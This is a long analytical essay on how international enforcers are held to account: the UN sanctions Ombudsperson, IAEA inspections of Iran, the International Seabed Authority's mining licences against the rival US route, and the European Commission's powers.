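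Fewer people are applying as well. The United Nations (2014) counted 51 cases by the end of January 2014, and only 61 more followed in the next eleven years. Some of the strongest cases may have come first, but Malanjum also found that many listed people did not know the office existed.

The office also depends on the organisation whose decisions it examines. The UN Secretariat controls the office's budget and administers its staff, and Malanjum wrote that the office was not fully autonomous. In one case Malanjum could not interview a petitioner on time because the UN was short of cash, and the committee had to grant him two extra months. He resigned in March 2025, effective in October.

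Names can stay on the list for many years if nobody petitions for their removal. The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026) includes a man who reportedly died in a drone strike in October 2012. The committee reviewed his entry in 2021 and amended it in 2025, but did not delete it until May 2026. There can be a reason to keep a dead man on the list, since his money may pass to his associates, but more than thirteen years is a long time to do so.

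Powerful people have another way off the list. In November 2025 the Security Council removed Syria's new president and one other person. Delegates welcomed the decision because it would help Syria's economic recovery, according to VisionFund's *SC-16214-6 November 2025* (2025). The Council made a political judgment about a country, and the president did not need the Ombudsperson to assess the evidence against him.

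### The lists without an Ombudsperson

The Ombudsperson serves only the list of al-Qaida and Islamic State supporters. The United Nations website lists thirteen other sanctions committees, which deal with al-Shabaab in Somalia, the Taliban, Iraq, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, Lebanon, North Korea, Libya, Guinea-Bissau, Yemen, South Sudan, Haiti and the Central African Republic.

People on those lists can send requests for removal to the "focal point", an office the Council created in the UN Secretariat in 2006, which passes them to the governments concerned. In 2024 the Council enabled the focal point to gather more information, but the committees still decide by consensus, and no independent official can shift the burden onto those who want to keep a name listed.

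Listed members of the Taliban had access to the Ombudsperson for eighteen months. They lost it in June 2011, when the Council moved them to a separate list on the same day that it strengthened the office. Governments wanted to be able to offer removal from the list as part of peace talks in Afghanistan. The main argument against extending the Ombudsperson to other lists is the same: sanctions in a civil war are a bargaining tool, and an official who weighs evidence might take away leverage that negotiators need. This argument has some force when the listed person is a militia commander, but much less when the committee has listed someone through mistaken identity.

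### Why judges could force the change

The dates suggest that the EU courts mattered a great deal. The Security Council created the Ombudsperson fifteen months after the 2008 judgment, and strengthened the office less than nine months after the General Court had called the first version inadequate. Political pressure also played a part, since world leaders had called for fair listing procedures at a UN summit in 2005 and a group of mostly European governments had been pressing for reform. Voters had only an indirect influence, through those governments. Few of them would have campaigned for a man accused of financing al-Qaida, so in cases like this an unelected court can be more useful than an election.

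The judges had leverage because the UN does not hold the bank accounts it orders frozen. The committee's decision could freeze Kadi's money only through an EU regulation and the banks that obeyed it, and EU judges could annul that regulation without claiming any power over the Security Council. If they kept annulling such regulations, the freeze would not apply in the EU. If an institution could carry out its own penalties, for example because it held the money itself, national judges would have no implementing law to annul.

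Courts have this leverage only where they are independent and their jurisdiction matters to the sanctions, and even then it does not always produce reform. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Swiss courts should have checked whether the listing of Khalaf Al-Dulimi, an Iraqi, was arbitrary before the authorities confiscated his assets. The Iraq list still has no Ombudsperson. A ruling about Switzerland and an ageing list probably put much less pressure on the Council than the Kadi ruling, which covered the whole EU and the main counter-terrorism list.

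Critics of the Kadi judgments object that they undermine a sanctions system that works only if every country applies it the same way. If German banks must release a man's money while Japanese banks must hold it, he will move his business to Germany. A court could also order governments to lift a freeze that the UN Charter obliges them to maintain. The legal scholar Gráinne de Búrca argued in 2010 that the Court of Justice had been too inward-looking, and that other courts might follow its example and set aside international law they disliked.

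One reply came from Miguel Poiares Maduro, the court's adviser in the first appeal, who suggested that EU courts might not have needed to step in if the UN had offered genuine review by an independent tribunal. On that view, the Council can restore uniformity by correcting its own errors, and the 2011 rule went some way towards that. The critics still have a point, because the 2013 judgment held that even the improved procedure did not provide effective judicial protection. The risk of conflicting decisions will remain until the Council accepts review by something closer to a court. That risk seems acceptable, since the alternative in 2008 was a uniform freeze that nobody outside the committee could question.

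### The five questions

National governments and legislatures authorised the Security Council's powers when they approved the UN Charter, which the US Senate did by 89 votes to 2 in 1945. The Council began listing individuals for sanctions half a century later, through resolutions that its fifteen members adopted without seeking any parliament's approval.

Anyone can read the names on the sanctions lists and the summaries of why they were listed, but the evidence stays with governments. Since 2024 petitioners have received a redacted copy of the Ombudsperson's report, but none of it is public. Malanjum suggested publishing redacted reports when petitions succeed, though he warned that governments might then share less with the Ombudsperson's office.

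People on the Security Council's al-Qaida and Islamic State list can challenge their listing before an independent Ombudsperson. People on the Council's other sanctions lists need to find a national or regional court that is willing to hear them.

The sanctions committee or the Security Council can remove a name from the list for all countries, while a court can lift the asset freeze only within its own jurisdiction.

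*Who can remove the officials, or withdraw the power?* The General Assembly elects ten of the Council's members for two-year terms. Nobody can remove the five permanent members, and each can veto any amendment of the Charter. British, French and American voters can, however, replace the governments that instruct their diplomats. The Ombudsperson's position is much weaker, because the office's present mandate expires in June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, while the sanctions have no end date. One permanent member could therefore end the review by vetoing the mandate's renewal, and the sanctions would stay in force.

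## Nuclear inspection and the International Atomic Energy Agency

In June 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear plants, and that the permanent members of the Security Council give up their veto over punishing countries that broke the rules. The Soviet Union refused. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which states created in 1957, can inspect nuclear sites but cannot impose sanctions.

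### The authority that nobody built

The plan began with a group of consultants to the US State Department. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped most of its thinking, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The consultants first looked for an inspection system that would make countries safe from one another. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, explains why they gave up. If every country could run its own uranium plants and had merely promised not to build bombs, each would suspect its rivals of cheating and feel pressure to cheat first, and inspectors alone could not police that competition.

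The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority instead. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as running research reactors. Inspectors would have a much easier job, because any dangerous plant the Authority didn't run would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants across many countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would have at least a year's warning before it had enough bombs to decide a war.

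The consultants used the word "accountability" and suggested that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, could oversee the Authority much as committees of the US Congress examine the budgets and conduct of American agencies. They saw no insurmountable difficulty in this, but their comparison overlooked the fact that Americans elect the members of congressional committees, while governments send diplomats to the Security Council.

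The consultants thought harder about the Authority's mandate, which was to take over only what security required and leave everything else in national and private hands. New discoveries would change which work counted as dangerous. The consultants left open whether governments, a UN organ or the Authority itself should then revise the mandate, and if the Authority had that power, it could have widened its own mandate.

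Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American plan to the UN on 14 June 1946 and added penalties for violations. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), also on Atomic Archive, he asked for fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. He insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a government that seized a plant might build a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for long debates.

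Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and only then discuss how to enforce the ban, and the veto would stay, according to a US government history, OSTI's *international control*. The order mattered because Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, even after the Authority had begun taking charge of other countries' uranium. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly.

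The Soviet Union also had good reason to expect to be outvoted. On 30 December, the UN commission considering the plan approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without a veto, a majority friendly to Washington could have decided who had broken the rules and how to punish them. The Americans feared that with a veto, a permanent member caught building a bomb could block its own punishment.

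A fairer voting system probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. But in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where his veto would still apply. At least in public, the Soviet Union was more willing to accept inspectors than to be judged by a majority vote.

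### Findings by majority, penalties by veto

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that governments do not use it to make weapons. Its board decides by majority whether a country has broken its obligations, but only the Security Council, whose permanent members have vetoes, can order sanctions. Baruch had wanted to keep these two powers together.

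The agency's Board of Governors has thirty-five member governments. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all member states elects the other twenty-two for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting. Choosing the Director General, who runs the agency and its inspectors, requires two thirds of the Board and the approval of the General Conference. The Soviet Union joined the Board from the start, presumably because a majority vote could do it little harm.

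Inspectors get their right of entry from a safeguards agreement between the agency and each country. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges every member without nuclear weapons to sign one. The government declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors check the records, measure samples, seal containers and install cameras. Checking declared material does not reveal what a government has left undeclared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been working towards a bomb at sites it had never declared.

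The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must declare far more, including uranium mines and the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors may also visit undeclared places, usually with a day's notice, to check that the declaration is complete. More than 140 countries apply the protocol. Iran applied it under its 2015 nuclear deal with the major powers but stopped in 2021. The agency's mandate therefore grew only in countries that agreed to the change, whereas the Security Council extended its sanctions lists by resolution.

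The ordinary agreement already contains a stronger tool, the special inspection, which the agency can request anywhere in a country when routine visits leave serious doubts. In February 1993 the agency requested one at two sites in North Korea. The government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

When the Board finds a country in non-compliance, it can demand a remedy, cut off technical help and report the country to the Security Council. The General Conference can also suspend the country's membership privileges by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommends it. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, four years after an exiled opposition group had exposed secret nuclear sites. The Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not. The pressure led to the 2015 deal, under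 which Iran accepted tight limits and extensive inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the agency had reported that Iran was complying.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites despite years of questions from inspectors, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined the bombing. Later that month, under a law passed by its parliament, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, as Xinhua reported in *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

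The timing of the vote made it easy for Iranians to see the inspectors and the bombers as parts of one campaign. But the vote did not authorise the bombing and probably did not cause it, since Israel's prime minister said he had ordered preparations months earlier.

In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo to resume full inspections. The agreement stalled after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions under the 2015 deal, according to Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution*. In November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand access and detailed information. A new war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it.

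On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China, which can each veto any new penalty, also joined Iran in a statement that the decision had no legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Twenty years earlier, Russia and China had let the Council impose sanctions. The Board's procedure had not changed since then, but its finding now led to no Council action because the two permanent members had changed their position.

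Inspectors have lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but cannot check. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

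Inspectors visited the undamaged Bushehr power station in September 2026. In a report on 13 November, the Director General, Rafael Grossi, encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting them back into the other sites (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the bombed sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). By then inspectors had been shut out of the main sites for more than sixteen months.

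Iran's complaint of bias is partly that the Board and the agency did not condemn attacks on sites under the agency's own safeguards. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board in November that these attacks were larger than Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor, which the world had condemned. His argument appears in *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*, published by Al-Ahed News, an outlet linked to Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah. The charge has some force against the Board, because the United States bombed the sites and then co-sponsored the Board's resolutions demanding access to them.

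This criticism applies less to the inspectors. They asked about the uranium traces years before the war, and Najafi himself cited sixteen consecutive agency reports that had verified Iran's implementation of the 2015 deal. The agency issued some of those reports while Washington was attacking the deal, so the inspectors have been willing to publish findings that a powerful member disliked.

### Who gets to read the findings

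Inspectors at an enrichment plant see its layout, its machines and the people who work there. With that information, a competitor could copy the machines, another government could build a bomb, and an enemy could choose targets. The standard safeguards agreement therefore requires the agency to protect confidential information and tightly limits what it may publish. The inspected country can also reject individual inspectors. Without these protections, many governments would refuse to join. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared exposing proprietary information.

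In June 2025 Iranian officials alleged that the agency had broken its promise to protect confidential information by passing some to Israel, including the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. Iranian media published documents in support, but outsiders could not check where they came from. Two weeks earlier, the agency had reported that Iran had obtained and analysed confidential agency documents.

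The bombing has made this fear harder to dismiss, whatever the truth about the earlier leaks. Gharibabadi suggested that the agency wanted access to find out how well American weapons had worked. Even an honest inspector would help answer that question, because a report on which uranium survived would also show what the bombs missed.

The agency's secrecy rules keep much more from the public than from rival governments. Raw data, such as plant drawings and camera footage, stay with the inspectorate. Its reports go to member governments, so the United States and Israel could read the ones on Iran after bombing it. The public has to wait for the Board to release them. The September 2026 report on Iran became public, but in mid-November readers knew the latest one only from passages in the press. The Board also met behind closed doors in September, and the public learned how Russia, China and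 Niger had voted because diplomats told reporters. This secrecy made it harder for voters in other member countries to judge what their delegates had done.

Wider publication has risks too. Libnanews points out that failing to verify that uranium is still in peaceful use is different from finding that someone has diverted it, and a hurried reader may miss the difference. Leaks carry the same risk, however, and leave out the context.

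In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's Director General, told a public meeting of the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The American government had used the alleged purchase in its case for war. The invasion went ahead within two weeks, so his statement did not stop the war, but because it was public, voters could later compare their leaders' claims with it.

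The agency could protect designs, names and footage while publishing its conclusions, its methods and every government's vote. Publishing the votes would reveal nothing about centrifuge design. Publishing full reports on a country at war is harder to defend, since even a general description of surviving nuclear material could guide the next strike.

### Lighter duties for the nuclear powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. They are also the permanent members of the Security Council. The treaty does not require them to accept safeguards, but each has volunteered to let the agency inspect some civilian sites and can exclude others for reasons of national security. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and accept inspection only at particular sites. The countries with the most destructive weapons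 face the least inspection, and five of them can veto penalties for everyone else. Indian critics have called the arrangement nuclear apartheid.

Its defenders reply that inspectors look for material that a government has secretly moved into weapons, so there is little point in inspecting a government that lawfully has such weapons. In return, countries without nuclear weapons can share in peaceful nuclear technology, gain some assurance that their neighbours are not arming, and have the five powers' promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The assurance has been valuable. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and today nine do, although alliances and cost also held the number down.

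The disarmament promise looks much weaker. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Countries without nuclear weapons have few ways to respond. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of twenty-five years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Countries without nuclear weapons can still complain at review conferences, but they gave up their best opportunity to make renewal depend on disarmament. The bargain is easier to defend as protection against new nuclear powers than as a way of holding the existing ones to account.

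### The five questions, for governments and for citizens

The agency's answers to the five questions depend heavily on whether a government or a citizen is asking.

| Question | Governments | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the power? | Each one that joined the agency and signed a safeguards agreement | Their parliaments, where these had a free vote on the treaties |
| Who can see its use? | Members read the reports, but not the raw data | They read what the Board releases and what diplomats leak |
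| Who can challenge a decision? | An inspected country can argue before the Board and take many disputes to arbitration | They have no procedure of their own |
| Who can reverse it? | A majority of the Board | They can only press their own government |
| Who can remove the officials, or withdraw the power? | The Board can refuse the Director General another term, and a country can leave the treaty | They can replace their own government, if it holds free elections |

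The standard agreement leaves a large gap in arbitration by excluding the Board's finding that it cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. That finding is the one most likely to bring a country before the Security Council. A listed al-Qaida suspect can now ask an independent Ombudsperson to examine the case, but a country has no equivalent when the Board makes this finding. The gap does less harm because governments can defend themselves far better than a person with a frozen bank account. But it lets Iran call every adverse vote political, with no independent tribunal to rule on that claim.

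The Director General has some protection from powerful members. The United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei after the dispute over Iraq, but it found too little support and accepted his reappointment in 2005. If Washington could have dismissed the agency's leader for contradicting it, that leader would have been more obedient and less useful to voters in any country.

The agency's mandate has stayed narrow for almost seventy years. The agency has not used its inspectors to regulate other technologies, and it still cannot punish anyone, which should reassure people who share Caplan's or Thiel's fear of mandate growth. But it has stayed within its limits partly because governments can refuse to let inspectors in. Any member may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Iran has kept inspectors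 out of the bombed sites without leaving the treaty or, according to Najafi, formally suspending its safeguards obligations.

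## Mining licences and the International Seabed Authority

Governments can keep nuclear inspectors off their territory, but no government owns the deep ocean floor, so the International Seabed Authority, based in Kingston, Jamaica, can license mining there without a host country's permission. It has issued exploration contracts since 2001, and under a treaty that most countries have joined, only the Authority may allow commercial mining. The United States never joined, and by late 2026 it was preparing to issue its own mining permits.

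### A shared resource and the states that sponsor miners

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating the seabed beyond national limits as the common heritage of mankind. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) wrote this idea into law. No state may claim this seabed, mining must benefit humankind as a whole, and members must share the proceeds fairly. Mining companies are most interested in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, where potato-sized nodules contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese.

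The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). A company can apply only if a member state sponsors it and takes responsibility for making it follow the rules. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), for example, has a fifteen-year contract from 2011 and is sponsored by Naoero, the Pacific island state long known as Nauru. NORI belongs to The Metals Company, a Canadian business listed on an American stock exchange. Naoero's roughly 12,000 people can vote out the government that is responsible for NORI, but a government that small may struggle to discipline a company that brings it income and employs most of the experts.

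The convention also sets sites aside for developing countries. An applicant for a nodule site normally offers an area big enough for two mines, divided into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority chooses one half to reserve for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining company, which has not yet mined anything. NORI's site came from these reserved areas. Naoero's sponsorship therefore gave a poor country a stake in seabed mining and gave a Canadian company access to sites that companies sponsored by richer countries could not have.

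The Authority's members may find it harder to share the proceeds of seabed mining than the sites. At the Authority's meetings in July 2026, the campaign group Oceans North cited a study's estimate that mines on land would lose 1.9 billion dollars in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the Authority would earn. The treaty provides for a commission to help developing countries that suffer such losses. Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle (2026) report in *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* that the members again failed to agree on how to elect this commission.

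### How a licence can win by two votes to thirty-four

All members sit in the Assembly, which approves the budget and elects the Secretary-General and the thirty-six members of the Council. The Council has four large consumers of the minerals, four of the biggest investors in seabed mining, four major exporters, six developing countries with special interests, and eighteen members chosen to balance the regions. The Council also elects the forty-one experts of the Legal and Technical Commission, who examine each application.

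If the Commission recommends a licence, a 1994 agreement makes it very hard for the Council to refuse. Opponents need two thirds of the votes cast and a majority in each of four voting groups (consumers, investors, exporters and developing countries).

Suppose all thirty-six Council members vote on a recommended licence, and everyone except two of the four investor countries wants to reject it. Rejection needs a two-thirds majority, which is twenty-four votes, so the thirty-four opponents have ten more than they need. But rejection also needs a majority of the investor countries, and they have split two against two, so the company gets its licence. The two countries that supported it may have mining companies of their own. Any thirteen supporters could also secure the licence, because they would leave only twenty-three votes against. The licence is also approved if the Council doesn't decide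 by the deadline, normally sixty days.

This gives the Commission great influence. Its members try to agree, but they can decide by a simple majority. Thirty of them attended in person in the summer of 2026, according to Ocean News & Technology's *International Seabed Authority's Legal & Technical Commission Advances Contractor Oversight*. If only those thirty had voted, sixteen experts could have approved an application that thirty-four governments could not then have stopped.

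The rule exists because companies spend heavily on surveys and fear that a hostile majority will refuse them a licence over the politics of the state sponsoring them. The 1982 text protected them more, since only a consensus in the Council could block a recommended licence. There is a good case for treating applicants this way when the requirements are clear, as they are for a driving licence, but the requirements for commercial mining are still unclear because governments are negotiating how much environmental harm to permit.

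A large majority of governments may be unable to prevent a mining licence, but most other decisions depend on consensus, so a handful of governments can block them. In 2021 Naoero invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to finish the rules for commercial mining, and five years later they are still unfinished. The convention also tells the Assembly to review the whole system every five years, but the last review was a decade ago. In July 2026 the African group and eighteen other governments wanted to begin a new one. China, Japan, India and Russia said that it would take time and money away from the mining rules, and the Assembly postponed it again.

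### Closeness to the industry

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. A body that licenses seabed mining is vulnerable to it because the mining companies supply most of the data and follow its work every day, while hardly any voters do. A narrow mandate can make this worse, because a body that licenses a single industry hears mostly from that industry, whereas an environment ministry hears from farmers, fishers and factories that want different things. A body licensing AI developers would face the same problem.

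The Commission meets in private unless it decides otherwise, so outsiders cannot see how its members weigh environmental evidence. The convention does bar members from having a financial interest in seabed mining, and the Commission's chair publishes a report after each session. The Authority defends the closed meetings on the grounds that applications contain trade secrets, which the convention forbids members to disclose. That is a good reason to keep maps of valuable ore private, but a poor reason to close discussions of environmental damage.

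The Council has begun to publish more about contractors. In July 2026 it welcomed the Commission's decision to name those whose performance needed attention, and asked for the naming to continue. But it negotiated that decision behind closed doors and adopted it in the final hour, without public debate.

Allegations that the Authority is too close to mining companies centre on The Metals Company. In 2019 its chief executive, Gerard Barron, addressed the Council from Nauru's seat. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Authority staff had given company executives data that helped them identify valuable sites in the areas reserved for developing countries. The Authority and the company denied doing anything improper.

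Michael Lodge, the British lawyer who had led the Authority since 2017, still faced these disputes when he sought a third term in the election of August 2024. Kiribati nominated him. The *New York Times* reported that Kiribati's ambassador had suggested to his opponent, the Brazilian oceanographer Leticia Carvalho, that she withdraw in return for a senior post at the Authority. Lodge denied any part in this and dismissed other allegations about his campaign as gossip. Carvalho, who had promised more transparency, won by 79 votes to 34.

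The election showed that governments can remove the head of an international licensor when they lose confidence in him. Citizens took part only through the governments that voted. Complaints continued under the new leader, and by July 2026 the Authority faced nineteen cases involving former staff. Its Finance Committee said it was not getting enough information and that the secretariat might have moved more money between budget sections than the rules allow. Carvalho replied that no such transfer had taken place and cited the independent auditors' report. The Assembly asked her staff to look into using the UN's auditors in future.

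The Assembly also allowed four contractors, including NORI, to sit in its public meetings in 2027 and to speak when invited. Greenpeace called this a scandalous conflict of interest, according to Ekolist.cz's *Greenpeace*. Ekolist.cz and dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) both reported that the companies had gained observer status, but the decision expressly withholds that status. The arrangement may make the companies' influence easier to see, since a company with its own seat has less reason to speak from a government's seat.

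The evidence for capture is strongest in exploration licensing, where the Council has never rejected an application that the Commission recommended. It is much weaker for commercial mining, because the Authority would have finished the mining rules years ago if it did whatever the industry wanted. The rules are still unfinished, 46 countries now support a moratorium or a pause, and the best-known company in the business has lost patience with the delay.

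### The American route around the Authority

In March 2025, The Metals Company announced that it would seek permission from the United States instead. On 24 April, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to speed up seabed mining permits, including for international waters. Within days, the company's American subsidiary applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US ocean agency.

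The legal basis is a 1980 American law, which Congress intended as a stopgap while countries negotiated the convention. The US government says that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, and that the Authority's rules are a contract binding only those who signed it. Carvalho says any mining outside the Authority would violate international law. In July 2026 the Assembly discussed asking an international court for an advisory opinion on the issue, but many governments thought the draft questions were not ready.

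In January 2026 NOAA began allowing companies to apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The Metals Company applied the next day and enlarged its proposed mining area from 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Parts of the new area overlap with sites that the company's subsidiaries already hold under contracts with the Authority. Other companies have also applied to the US government. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, by the journalists Alberts and Alegría, found that American applications and licences in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone cover about half as much seabed as the Authority has designated for mining there. In total, the applicants' areas overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved for the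 Enterprise.

NOAA expects to decide by mid-December whether to certify The Metals Company's application, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Certification would not permit mining. An environmental review and another round of public comments would come first, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). The company expects the process to end by March 2027. Erik Noble, a senior NOAA official, told an industry conference in November that the agency would issue its first mining permit within twelve months, according to Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

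### What the Authority can do about it

The Authority has no power over NOAA, but it can question its own contractors. In July 2025 the Council asked for an inquiry into whether any of them were breaking their contracts, which require them to respect the Authority's control of seabed mining. The Commission singled out NORI and its sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining Limited. NORI asked what the questions meant and what their legal basis was, and the Commission's chair replied that the Commission was not in session.

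In June 2026 both companies sued in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of an international court in Hamburg. It was the first time contractors had taken the Authority there. On 18 July the judges unanimously ordered the Authority to explain its questions and follow due process (ITLOS, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026), but they declined to suspend the inquiry. The convention does not let them second-guess the Authority's discretionary decisions, but they held that fair procedure is a separate matter, which they can enforce.

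Barron said in The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) that the orders put the Authority under "meaningful judicial oversight". The Authority answered in its *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* that the orders do not prejudge the merits. Barron is right on the narrower point about oversight. NORI got an order protecting its right to a fair procedure six weeks after it sued, whereas Kadi waited almost seven years for his first court victory.

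Two days after the orders, the Council approved NORI's request to extend its expiring contract, as the Commission had recommended. Greenpeace objected that the American application drew on data NORI had collected under that contract. Several governments replied that an extension did not settle the inquiry. They could hardly have refused, because the 1994 agreement requires an extension when a contractor has tried in good faith to carry out its plan. The Commission has until July 2027 to give the two companies the information they asked for, and by then their parent company may already have an American mining permit.

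The Metals Company can therefore keep its contracts with the Authority while it seeks a US permit. Mining companies and the United States have the easy exit that Tobin valued, but the people who share ownership of the seabed do not. The threat of leaving gives companies more influence over the rules, since each year of delay now makes a US permit more attractive. It also weakens voters in the 46 countries that want a pause, because mining could begin even if their governments won every vote at the Authority.

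The Authority's narrow mandate lets it discipline a contractor but gives it no power over the parent company, the ships or the smelters. Member governments could penalise their own companies for helping, or block imports of the metal. Enforcement would then depend on national authorities, as it does with the Security Council's sanctions, and members that want the metal might not cooperate.

### The five questions, in Kingston and in Washington

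| Question | The Authority | The American route |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the power? | The states that ratified the convention | The US Congress, for American citizens and companies |
| Who can see its use? | Anyone can follow the public meetings, but the Commission meets in private | The public can read and comment on most applications |
| Who can challenge a decision? | Contractors and member states, in the Seabed Disputes Chamber | Anyone with a valid legal interest at stake, in a federal court |
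| Who can reverse it? | The Council can end a contract for serious and persistent breaches | NOAA, a court or Congress |
| Who can remove the officials, or withdraw the power? | The Assembly can replace the Secretary-General every four years, but withdrawing the power means amending the convention | American voters, through the president and Congress |

An American citizen can challenge the national route more easily. On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application without publishing the documents behind it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). They could not have brought such a case against the Authority, because the Chamber does not hear cases from campaign groups.

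A tuna fisher in Vanuatu, whose government fears that mining will harm the fishery, has less protection under either system. She can send NOAA a comment, but she cannot vote for the American officials who will read it. She can vote for a government that has one seat in the Authority's Assembly, but if the Authority licensed the same mine, she could not challenge the decision in the Chamber herself.

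## The European Commission, an enforcer with an elected parliament

A fisher in Portugal has more say than the one in Vanuatu because she can vote for a parliament that can dismiss the European Commission, which enforces the EU's fishing rules. No other international enforcer of comparable size can be dismissed by an elected parliament. The Commission has twenty-seven members, one from each EU country, and about 32,000 staff. The EU has some features of a federation, but its member states created it by treaty and can leave it, as Britain did in 2020.

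### What the Commission can do to companies and states

In competition cases, Commission inspectors can enter a company's offices unannounced and copy its files. The Commission can fine a cartel member up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, block a merger, and make a government recover an illegal subsidy. In 2016 it ordered Ireland to collect 13 billion euros in tax from Apple against the Irish government's wishes, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the order in 2024. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of 890 million euros under a law on the largest online platforms, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

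The Commission cannot fine a government directly, but it can ask the Court of Justice to do so. In 2021 the Court fined Poland a million euros a day for ignoring an order to suspend a disciplinary body for judges. Poland refused to pay, and the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds.

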